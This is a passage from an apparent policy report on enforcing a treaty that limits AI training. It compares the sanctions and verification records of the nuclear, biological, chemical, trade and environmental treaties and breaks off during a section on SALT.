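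He would treat every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise. The Board could then decide how seriously to treat the non-compliance. It had told the Security Council about Libya "for information purposes only", and Libya faced no new sanctions. The United States lifted some of its existing sanctions on Libya within weeks.

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, doubts that better definitions would help. None of the IAEA's cases had followed the straightforward path in the Statute, and he expects governments would argue about any new wording as soon as they had to apply it. He wants the Board to keep its freedom to look for diplomatic solutions. The pause that Europe obtained from Iran in 2003 is an example of what that freedom can achieve.

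Goldschmidt has the better answer for most cases because he separates the finding from the punishment. The Board could have recorded South Korea's violation, praised its honesty and asked for nothing more. Findlay is right that the decision would still be political, since some governments would resist even a mild finding against an ally. But an AI treaty will need the same distinction. Companies will miscount their training compute or miss a reporting deadline, and if every finding threatened sanctions, the treaty body would soon stop making findings.

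### Iran and the treaty in 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. According to the Saudi Gazette, the resolution cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board again postponed its report to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks.

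The report went to the Council fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026. By then the European governments had brought back the earlier UN sanctions through the 2015 deal's snapback procedure, though Russia and China dispute that the sanctions are in force. The IAEA board passed the resolution by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Murphy considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes. The resolution itself supports a diplomatic settlement (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

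Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. Inspectors visited Bushehr in September 2026 but haven't returned to the bombed sites. In a report on 13 November, the Agency stated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Agency proposed a gradual return of inspectors and acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation".

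At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

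Najafi's complaint has some merit for the bombed sites. The model safeguards agreement lets a state temporarily limit access for reasons such as a major safety problem, and a government that expects more air strikes has some reason to hide what survived the last ones. But the state must then promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work, and Iran has kept them away from these sites for seventeen months. The complaint also doesn't apply to the June 2025 finding, which concerned conduct before the war.

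The NPT's wider membership has been unable to agree on what to say about any of this. The parties hold a Review Conference about every five years and adopt its final document by consensus. The first draft at the 2026 conference in New York mentioned Iran's "non-compliance". Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that later versions removed the word, as well as any expression of concern about North Korea's programme. The parties still failed to adopt the weaker text on 22 May, apparently because the United States insisted on references to Iran's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

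The 2026 Review Conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, and its president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more mildly that such conferences shouldn't concentrate on regional disputes. The treaty's obligations don't depend on a final document. However, the IAEA Board could pass a resolution on Iran four months later because it votes by majority, whereas one dispute blocked everything else at the conference.

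Iran can also leave the NPT, which limits how much pressure the Board can apply. In June 2025 its foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to do so. Withdrawal requires only three months' notice and would end Iran's safeguards agreement, along with the inspectors' legal right to see the missing uranium.

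## What happens when the Biological Weapons Convention is broken?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has no inspectors. It also has no sanctions clause and no organisation that could find a party in breach. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult that party under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

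### Consultation and complaint

Under Article V, the parties "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" that arise over the treaty. A government usually begins by asking the other government privately. If it isn't satisfied with the answer, it can request a formal consultative meeting of all the parties. The parties developed this procedure at later conferences. In 1991 they agreed that an informal meeting on procedure should take place within 30 days of the request and the formal one within 60, according to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

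If an AI treaty copied this timetable and Ruritania's rival asked for a meeting on the tenth day of the secret training run, the meeting could open as late as the 70th day, almost seven weeks after the training finished. The meeting could then reach conclusions only if Ruritania agreed to them, because consultative meetings reach conclusions by consensus.

The lawyer Jozef Goldblat saw this weakness in 1972. He wrote that friendly states don't need such a procedure and that hostile ones won't make it work (cited in Zanders, 2023, *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*).

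Article VI lets any party that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, which the accuser has to gather itself because the convention has no inspectors. The Council may then start an investigation, but it isn't required to. Every party promises to cooperate with an investigation, though the treaty doesn't describe how one would work. A state that refused to let investigators in would be breaking Article VI, but the other parties could only complain to the Council again.

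The negotiators considered a stronger arrangement but dropped it. Zanders explains that an early draft of the treaty came with a resolution for the Security Council to adopt once the treaty took effect, which would have committed the Council to act on complaints and ruled out a veto. A party can still complain without asking the others first, but the case then passes to the Council, and the treaty provides no way to return it to the parties if the Council does nothing.

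To build confidence, the parties have also invited one another to submit yearly reports on matters such as their laboratories. In 2022, 99 of the 184 parties submitted one. No treaty body analyses the reports or checks whether they are true.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive requests for consultative meetings. It also had the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the early 1970s, while joining the treaty, it expanded the programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

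In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked for an explanation the following March, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and no outsider could examine the bodies or visit the city's military laboratory. UNIDIR mentions the talks between the two governments as an early use of the convention's Article V that had limited success. In 1994 American and Russian researchers showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

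Other governments learned about the wider Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet government in private and obtained visits to four sites in January 1991. The visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as peaceful research, but their hosts denied any weapons work. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

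That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits ended in the mid-1990s amid disputes over access, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has publicly assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

No party ever took the Soviet case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After 1989 Britain and the United States also had reasons to keep quiet, because they were negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev over German unification and arms reductions, and a public scandal could have weakened him. The violations continued through the treaty's first seventeen years, and the official admission came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

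### Cuba and the insects

UN Library Geneva (2022) counts only two requests for a formal consultative meeting. The first came from Cuba. On 21 October 1996 an American crop-spraying plane flew over the island, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. Cuban authorities later found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, and linked it to a cloud they had seen behind the plane. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make himself visible to a Cuban airliner.

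Cuba asked for a meeting on 30 June 1997, and the parties met from 25 to 27 August. Each side had half an hour to present its case, and further statements followed. Several governments thought they needed more time, so the parties invited written comments by 27 September. Twelve states sent comments according to Zanders, or thirteen according to UNIDIR. In December the British chairman reported that the complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible.

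UNIDIR reasonably calls this a procedural success, because both countries got a hearing and Cuba did not pursue the matter. But the United States opposed the investigation Cuba had asked for, and Zanders points out that neither country used the other means available. Cuba could have sought an inquiry by the UN Secretary-General, who has a mandate to investigate alleged use of biological weapons. The United States could have asked for independent DNA tests to find out where the insects came from, which might have cleared it if its account was true.

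### Russia's complaint of 2022

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that captured documents proved the United States was funding a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Much of this material had been public for years. It described an American effort, begun after the Cold War, to secure dangerous germs and give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

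Russia presented its claims to the Security Council three times before it sent the United States written questions on 13 June, with a ten-day deadline. The United States responded on time that the attached documents were mostly unreadable, and promised to reply within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and requested a consultative meeting on 29 June.

The meeting opened on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September, with 89 parties taking part. Ukraine and the United States answered the questions they had received, but the Russian delegation kept adding new ones. On the first day of the September session, other delegates discovered that the Russian delegation was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. Eight states, including Russia, eventually sponsored the statement. The meeting reached no agreed conclusion.

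On 24 October Russia made the first complaint ever under Article VI. It proposed that the Security Council set up a commission of the Council's fifteen members. Russia and the United States would both have judged a case in which they were opponents, and Ukraine would have had no seat. The commission was to report by 30 November, in time for the treaty's review conference.

The Council voted on 2 November. The proposal needed nine votes and got two, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France opposed it, and all ten elected members abstained. According to Zanders, the elected members had agreed to abstain together so that they wouldn't appear divided. Some had wanted a precise mandate for the commission, since any investigation would set a precedent. Several later said that a state which had failed to persuade a consultative meeting should bring new evidence.

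The vote stopped a badly designed investigation, but it couldn't show that Ukraine was innocent. The UN's disarmament office told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but said it had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. Russia cited that limitation to dismiss the office's assessment. In August 2023 the Russian delegation said it might reopen the consultations whenever it obtained new evidence.

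States that keep their promises also benefit from verification. A government falsely accused of a secret training run would want inspectors who could examine its chips and publish what they found. Their findings might not satisfy the accuser, as Russia's rejection of the findings on Syrian chemical weapons suggests, but they would give everyone else better evidence than the two sides' claims.

### Is the missing sanctions clause to blame?

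Suppose the BWC had contained the Chemical Weapons Convention's enforcement clause in 1980, but still had no inspectors. The United States would have had reports of a deadly outbreak and a Soviet explanation that nobody could disprove. It is hard to imagine two-thirds of the parties voting to punish a superpower on that evidence. The United States could also punish the Soviet Union without such a clause. That January it had stopped most of its grain sales to the Soviets in response to the invasion of Afghanistan.

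By 1990 Britain and the United States had much better evidence of a violation but chose not to publicise it. An enforcement clause would have given them another option, but they probably would not have used it, for the same reasons they avoided the Security Council.

Sanctions that depend on a finding of a violation wouldn't greatly worry a government confident that it could keep inspectors out of its laboratories. The prospect of sanctions might still have discouraged the Soviet leadership from expanding the programme.

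The lack of verification seems to explain more of the BWC's failure than the lack of a stated penalty does, at least before 1989. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also names no penalty, supports this view. Its inspectors gave the IAEA's Board enough evidence to find North Korea in non-compliance, although the Security Council was then slow to act. The parties to the BWC have never made a formal finding against any state.

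The comparison has limits because nuclear material is easier to count than germs. The same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a programme can destroy its stocks before a visit and grow new ones from a vial. Even inspectors with wide access might have missed some of the Soviet work. An AI agreement would have to deal with both chips, which inspectors can count, and models, which are at least as easy to hide as a vial.

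A treaty without either protection can still achieve something. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the Convention a major part of the credit. But many governments had little use for weapons that are unpredictable and widely abhorred, so they may have found the Convention easy to obey. A large AI model could earn money and strengthen an army, so many more governments would be tempted to break a limit on training.

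### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would add both verification and an enforcement procedure. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations, and it would have created an organisation much like the OPCW.

Negotiators were close to agreeing on the enforcement article by October 1999. *Article V* (Sims, 1999) compares the draft with its main model, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Like Article XII of that convention, the draft would have let the members' conference suspend a violator's rights, recommend measures to the other parties and refer cases to the United Nations. It added that suspended rights would return only once the conference decided that the state had complied.

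These powers were modest. The organisation could not expel a member, and no measure was automatic. Sims thought fixing penalties in advance would have been unrealistic, because states find it hard to agree on them even after a violation. The drafters also left the words "including sanctions" out of the article's title, although they appear in the titles of the corresponding articles in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests.

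Only details remained in dispute. Some governments wanted to call the recommended measures "collective", which suggested organised and severe action. Others preferred "joint", because "collective measures" reminded them of Security Council sanctions they disliked. A mediator proposed "cooperative", and Sims suggested dropping the adjective if that failed too. The negotiators also disagreed about which UN bodies to name.

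The talks collapsed over other matters. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's text. It argued that the inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat, since so much equipment has peaceful uses. It also argued that they could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Some developing countries had been pressing for looser export controls, which Western governments refused. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement.

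The enforcement article evidently didn't cause the protocol to fail, which is some evidence against the claim that such clauses drive states away. But the article allowed so little that the evidence is limited, and a clause that obliged the parties to cut off a violator's trade might have met much stronger resistance. The American complaint about inspections is more relevant to AI, since inspectors checking a training run could also learn how a company builds its models.

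### The talks since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda at the December 2022 review conference. Russia blocked the final declaration because other parties wanted it to mention the consultative meeting and the Security Council vote, but the conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and decides by consensus.

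Kazakhstan (2024) proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety to the group. A party that believed a violation had put it in danger could request help through the agency while the Security Council was considering its case. The agency would also help members cooperate in an investigation ordered by the Council. This would give the Council some of the practical support it lacked in 2022, but the Council still could not order an investigation without enough votes.

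At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump promised that his administration would pioneer an AI-based verification system for the treaty, according to *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in the personal newsletter Malone News. The essay describes hypothetical software that would search scientific papers, DNA orders, shipments and financial records for signs of a hidden programme. Such a system might help inspectors decide where to look, but they would still need the right to enter the building. In August 2026, the American delegation in Geneva was raising questions about the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

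CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the working group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of its draft report by the end of that month. The passages on compliance and verification were nearly complete, but they include a list of subjects that future discussions on verification might cover, so adopting them would not by itself create an inspectorate.

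The talks have also addressed sanctions, mainly how to limit them. One disputed topic was "unilateral coercive measures", a term for economic and trade sanctions that governments impose on their own authority. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) describes a related dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports.

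As of early December 2026, the outcome was still open, and the group's last session was scheduled for 7–11 December. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and either could block the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could collapse without an agreement. The group's chairman cautioned that even with an agreement, some decisions might have to wait until the 2032 review conference unless the parties found a way to put them into effect at the next one in 2027.

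## Do treaties with enforcement clauses work better?

The chemical, nuclear and biological weapons treaties differ in their inspections, their members and the weapons they cover, so comparing the three can't isolate the effect of a sanctions clause. A comparison of many treaties has a better chance. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled decades of statistical research on what treaties achieve. Most of the treaties examined did not measurably produce the effects their drafters wanted. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice open to negotiators that seemed to improve results.

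The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not, and a few seemed to do harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, tended to have more child labour afterwards. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference.

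Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that future treaties outside trade and finance "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement mechanisms. If that applies to arms control, it is a strong argument for writing sanctions into an AI treaty.

### How much of the evidence is about security?

In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier explained that the study counted a treaty as having an enforcement mechanism if it provided for a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Fines and expulsion from a treaty body would qualify. The study's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had proposed a broader analysis that included "naming and shaming" and measures that states use without an enforcement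 clause.

The narrower definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out a lot. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would presumably count as having no enforcement mechanism, even though the Security Council imposed severe sanctions on North Korea and Iran.

The sample is a bigger problem. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that only two of the five environmental treaties had an enforcement mechanism, and that none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had one. On those figures, the favorable evidence for enforcement outside trade and finance comes from two environmental treaties, and the study had no security treaty with an enforcement mechanism to compare with the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention was either missing from the sample or coded as having no enforcement mechanism, despite Article XII.

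Trade and finance allow a fairer comparison because the study has the most treaties of each kind there, nine with enforcement mechanisms and 11 without. Both kinds worked, and the study found no advantage for enforcement mechanisms in this group. Perhaps a clause adds little when each country can easily raise its own tariffs in response to a violation.

The effect sizes are also hard to translate into policy. The original studies measured outcomes as different as investment and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by a measure of its uncertainty. A value of 2 means chance alone would rarely produce such a result. But the value doesn't show whether the treaty reduced violations by one per cent or by half, because a large study of a tiny effect can yield a higher value than a small study of a large one.

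Treaties aren't assigned to countries at random, either, so researchers compare countries that joined with countries that didn't, or the same countries before and after joining, and try to adjust for other differences. These comparisons can easily miss an effect that matters. If a nuclear weapons treaty restrained only three governments out of 190, the effect might not show up in the statistics, though three more nuclear powers would be a serious matter.

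In the same study, treaties had larger effects when measured at signing than after they gained legal force, which Poirier attributes to the contacts and publicity that surround negotiations. Penalties can't explain much of the effect at signing, because no one can impose them until the treaty has legal force. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, which is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that starts with the United States and China.

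### Do governments cheat, or do they fall short?

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether punishment is the right response to most treaty violations. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose and usually fall short because the rules are unclear, they lack the money or skill to comply, or social and economic conditions change in ways they can't control. Sanctions don't help a government that can't afford to build a destruction plant. The Chayeses recommended clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They called the effort to put sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time", a claim that *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (Yang, 2006) quotes and disputes.

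They also had practical objections. Sanctions hurt the states that impose them, work best against weak countries, and can set off rounds of retaliation that do more damage than the violation did. These objections hold even if the violation was deliberate.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that governments usually comply with treaties but argue that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestras now play easier music.

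Governments also rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Governments can keep a shallow treaty without the threat of punishment because they would gain almost nothing by cheating. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of complying.

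They illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. If the countries agree to cut tariffs by five per cent, the threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Even the threat of returning to high tariffs forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they show why a penalty that works for a modest treaty may be too weak for an ambitious one.

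Many treaties with good compliance were shallow. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed their total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In 1985, European governments agreed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, points out that several governments had already done so when they signed.

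The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the most ambitious arms treaty of its time, had worse problems. It limited the size of warships, but two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced. These governments had skilled naval engineers, so misunderstanding the treaty doesn't explain the discrepancies. The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

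The theory does not easily explain the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which was deep but had no sanctions clause. Downs and colleagues suggest that the treaty may be less deep than it looks, because the Soviet system that built the missiles no longer exists. But the United States and the Soviet Union finished destroying the missiles in the first half of 1991, before the Soviet Union collapsed. A deep treaty can evidently work without a sanctions clause if both governments have come to want what it requires.

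### What changed when oil tankers faced detention?

The most useful evidence comes from oil pollution by tankers, which governments tried to reduce with two different kinds of rule. From 1954 they limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Inspectors could seldom catch a ship in the act, and discharges ran at three to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 governments required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it no longer mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost every owner who had to install them did so.

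Supporters of the Chayeses' view credit the new rule's transparency, because port inspectors can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also refuse or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Both explanations are probably right, since detention would have achieved little if inspectors couldn't tell which ships to detain.

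This comparison avoids many of the problems of comparing unrelated treaties, because the pollution and the industry stayed the same. But it can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of changing what was regulated. It also concerns shipowners, whose ships a port can detain, rather than a government that has decided to cheat.

An AI treaty could apply the same idea. A secret training run is hard to catch while it is happening, as a discharge at sea is, but unregistered chips would be easier to detect, like a missing tank. Parties could refuse to sell, service or license chips that an owner hadn't registered. An exporter could then respond to a missing certificate without waiting for a political body to decide that a government had trained a forbidden model.

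### Which description fits a limit on training?

The MIRI draft's ceiling would be a deep commitment for any country with a large AI industry, because developers had already passed it many times by 2025 and the next models would be worth a lot of money. The theory of Downs and colleagues therefore seems the better guide to the ceiling itself, and it fits the Ruritanian case, in which the government understood the treaty but still built a secret site.

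A deep treaty doesn't always create a strong temptation to cheat. In an assurance game, a government would change its behaviour enormously under the treaty but have little desire to cheat as long as it trusted its rival to stop.

Many of the treaty's smaller duties fit the Chayeses' account. Some governments will register chips late, lack people who can audit a data centre, or disagree about whether fine-tuning counts as part of the original training run. Patience worked for a problem of this kind when the United States and Russia were slow to destroy their chemical weapons.

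The Chayeses also argued that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less. That is true only if discovery reduces what the state gains, and finding Ruritania's secret site wouldn't reduce its gain unless someone then stopped the training run.

The temptation to break a treaty may also change during its life. Downs and colleagues observe that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but that such changes can also undermine cooperation. If better algorithms make a training run just over the ceiling far more valuable, a penalty that was sufficient when governments signed the treaty may no longer deter them. A serious accident could instead reduce the temptation.

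Good compliance alone wouldn't prove that an AI treaty was working. If governments set the ceiling above anything developers planned to build, every party could comply for years without changing any training runs. Inspectors and governments might gain useful practice, but they couldn't learn much from the record about what would happen once the ceiling began to restrict training.

### When do states leave punishment unwritten?

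Governments may expect to punish violations even when a treaty doesn't mention punishment. Koremenos (2014) studies this possibility using a random sample of international agreements. Almost half of the agreements on economics and human rights contain formal punishment provisions, but the share is much lower for agreements on the environment and security. When an agreement does provide for punishment, it usually gives the task to an existing international organisation.

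The figure for human rights is surprising, since Hoffman and colleagues apparently found no enforcement mechanisms in the human rights treaties they examined. The two projects used different samples and definitions, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. But the difference is a reason to be careful with claims that a certain percentage of treaties are "enforceable".

Koremenos asks why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment clause while the International Coffee Agreements have detailed ones. She argues that states sometimes leave such clauses out deliberately. According to its abstract, *What's left out and why?* uses a statistical model to predict which agreements should have enforcement provisions, given the problem they address. It then treats agreements that lack the predicted provisions as possible cases where states rely on informal punishment.

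Dozens of coffee exporters had reason to sell a little more than their quotas, and officials could count the excess in bags and deduct it from a later quota. Nuclear violations are rarer, and no two have been alike. Major powers may want the freedom to treat South Korea's confession differently from Iran's concealment, and they can penalize violators without a treaty that authorizes it. Informal punishment therefore seems most plausible when a few powerful states care about the rule and can act on their own.

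The lack of an enforcement clause doesn't show that governments planned to punish violations informally. The negotiators may have failed to agree on a clause, or they may not have intended to punish anybody. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for years, which is hard to reconcile with a dependable informal threat. Governments that want their rivals to expect punishment need some way to communicate that threat, whether in the treaty or outside it.

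AI training has something in common with both examples. A declared run that goes two per cent over its approved size is like an excess shipment of coffee, and a fixed response would avoid a lot of argument. A secret run by a major power is more like the nuclear cases. Drafters could set standard consequences for small overruns without deciding in advance how to treat every serious violation.

### Montreal, Kyoto and penalties that someone wants to impose

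A severe penalty in a treaty doesn't help if nobody wants to impose it. Yang calls enforcement a public good, because every party benefits from it but each would rather leave it to another. The economist Scott Barrett concludes that a penalty is credible only if the states that must impose it would be better off doing so after a violation. The treaties on the ozone layer and the climate differ in whether their penalties are credible.

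The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It bans trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later restrictions covered some products that contain them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Members had an incentive to apply the ban because it kept factories in non-member countries from undercutting companies that had accepted the limits. The threat grew as more countries joined. Rich members also paid developing countries to switch to other chemicals, and every UN member eventually joined.

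The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries between 2008 and 2012. Under its compliance rules, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent as a penalty. It also lost the right to sell emission permits. These rules depended on the violator to punish itself, although they looked tougher than those in most environmental treaties. The country could ask for a looser limit in the next period to offset the penalty, postpone the debt again, or leave the treaty.

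Canada's emissions had risen when they were supposed to fall, and in December 2011 it gave a year's notice that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. The withdrawal took effect just before the first commitment period ended. Canada's environment minister said that staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The United States had never ratified the protocol, and no trade restriction gave either country a reason to take part.

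The coffee agreements show that deductions from a future quota can be useful. Importing countries also belonged to those agreements and could turn away coffee without the right papers, so an exporter couldn't simply ignore its smaller quota. An AI treaty might deduct an overrun from a party's computing limit for the following year. The deduction would have the same weakness as Kyoto's unless inspectors or chip suppliers could hold the party to the lower limit.

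The Montreal Protocol's success was only partly due to trade restrictions. Downs and colleagues quote a 1994 paper by Barrett, which suggested that the protocol might not have brought much more benefit than countries would have achieved without it. Other economists argued that it mostly codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Governments later tightened the limits considerably, but by then companies had found affordable substitutes for CFCs. A government that gives up large training runs has no equally good substitute, so the same kind of penalty would have to overcome a much stronger temptation to break the agreement.

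The trade ban was also aimed at countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol had a gentle non-compliance procedure for members that broke the rules, but Victor finds that it could handle only minor violations. Russia, which openly broke the protocol in the 1990s, changed course in response to large payments and threats of trade sanctions from outside the procedure.

Denying chips to a violator could sometimes meet Barrett's test. A government that fears Ruritania's AI programme gains security by cutting off its chip supply, and a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill can sell the same chips to someone else. The threat is weaker if the chipmaker has unsold stock or if Ruritania can buy from a competitor. A total trade embargo is less credible because exporters of food, cars and machinery would lose customers and get nothing in return.

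Expulsion would be a particularly poor penalty. Yang notes that it can hurt a state when membership brings valuable privileges, as in the World Trade Organization, but that many treaties consist mainly of burdens. If an AI treaty offered no chips or other benefits, expelling Ruritania would only free it from the ceiling it had broken.

### Who agrees to a strong clause?

A government that already plans to obey a treaty gives up little by accepting harsh penalties for violations, so it is more likely to accept them than one that hopes to cheat. If ten governments negotiate and only the six that plan to obey accept a strong clause, researchers will later find perfect compliance among the six and could credit the clause, even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

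Selection can also make enforcement look less effective than it is. Negotiators may add penalties mainly where they expect cheating, so treaties with penalties might have more violations than treaties without them, even if the penalties prevented many others. Since both effects are plausible, simply comparing compliance rates can't show whether the clause helped, or even whether the comparison overstates or understates its effect.

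Trade offers some evidence that demanding commitments and enforcement develop together. Under the older trade rules, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once in almost half a century. When governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and reversed the voting rule, so retaliation would go ahead unless every member opposed it. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper cuts would have been impossible without this protection against cheating. That is plausible, but governments may have become more willing to accept both changes because they had come to value open trade.

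A government's response to a proposed enforcement clause in an AI treaty could help show whether it plans to comply. A country that rejects even mild penalties for an undeclared training site may want to keep the option of using one. It might also fear a false accusation, so its response would be more informative if the draft included an impartial finding and a quick way to lift sanctions. Downs and colleagues raise the possibility of limiting membership to states that won't need to break the rules often, but a limit on training can't leave out the United States or China, however tempted either might be to break it.

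The Montreal Protocol's history gives drafters reason to doubt that they can start without penalties and add them once governments trust one another. Its parties postponed the details of the non-compliance procedure until most of the commitments were in place. Victor writes that by then, countries that feared strong enforcement knew what they might be punished for and would agree only to a soft procedure. Scher and colleagues' plan to build up an AI treaty in stages could meet the same resistance unless the parties settle the penalties before they know which countries are likely to face them.

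## When can verification and reciprocity replace sanctions?

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles for decades without agreeing on a penalty for breaking the limits. They relied on verification and reciprocity. Each watched the other and could go back to building missiles if the other cheated. If two enemies could limit the weapons they feared most this way, the United States and China might be able to limit AI training without an enforcement clause.

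### Limits without penalties

The first agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. The two sides used satellites to check compliance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), and each promised not to interfere with the other's verification. They also promised not to conceal anything deliberately. Missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build, so satellites could count them.

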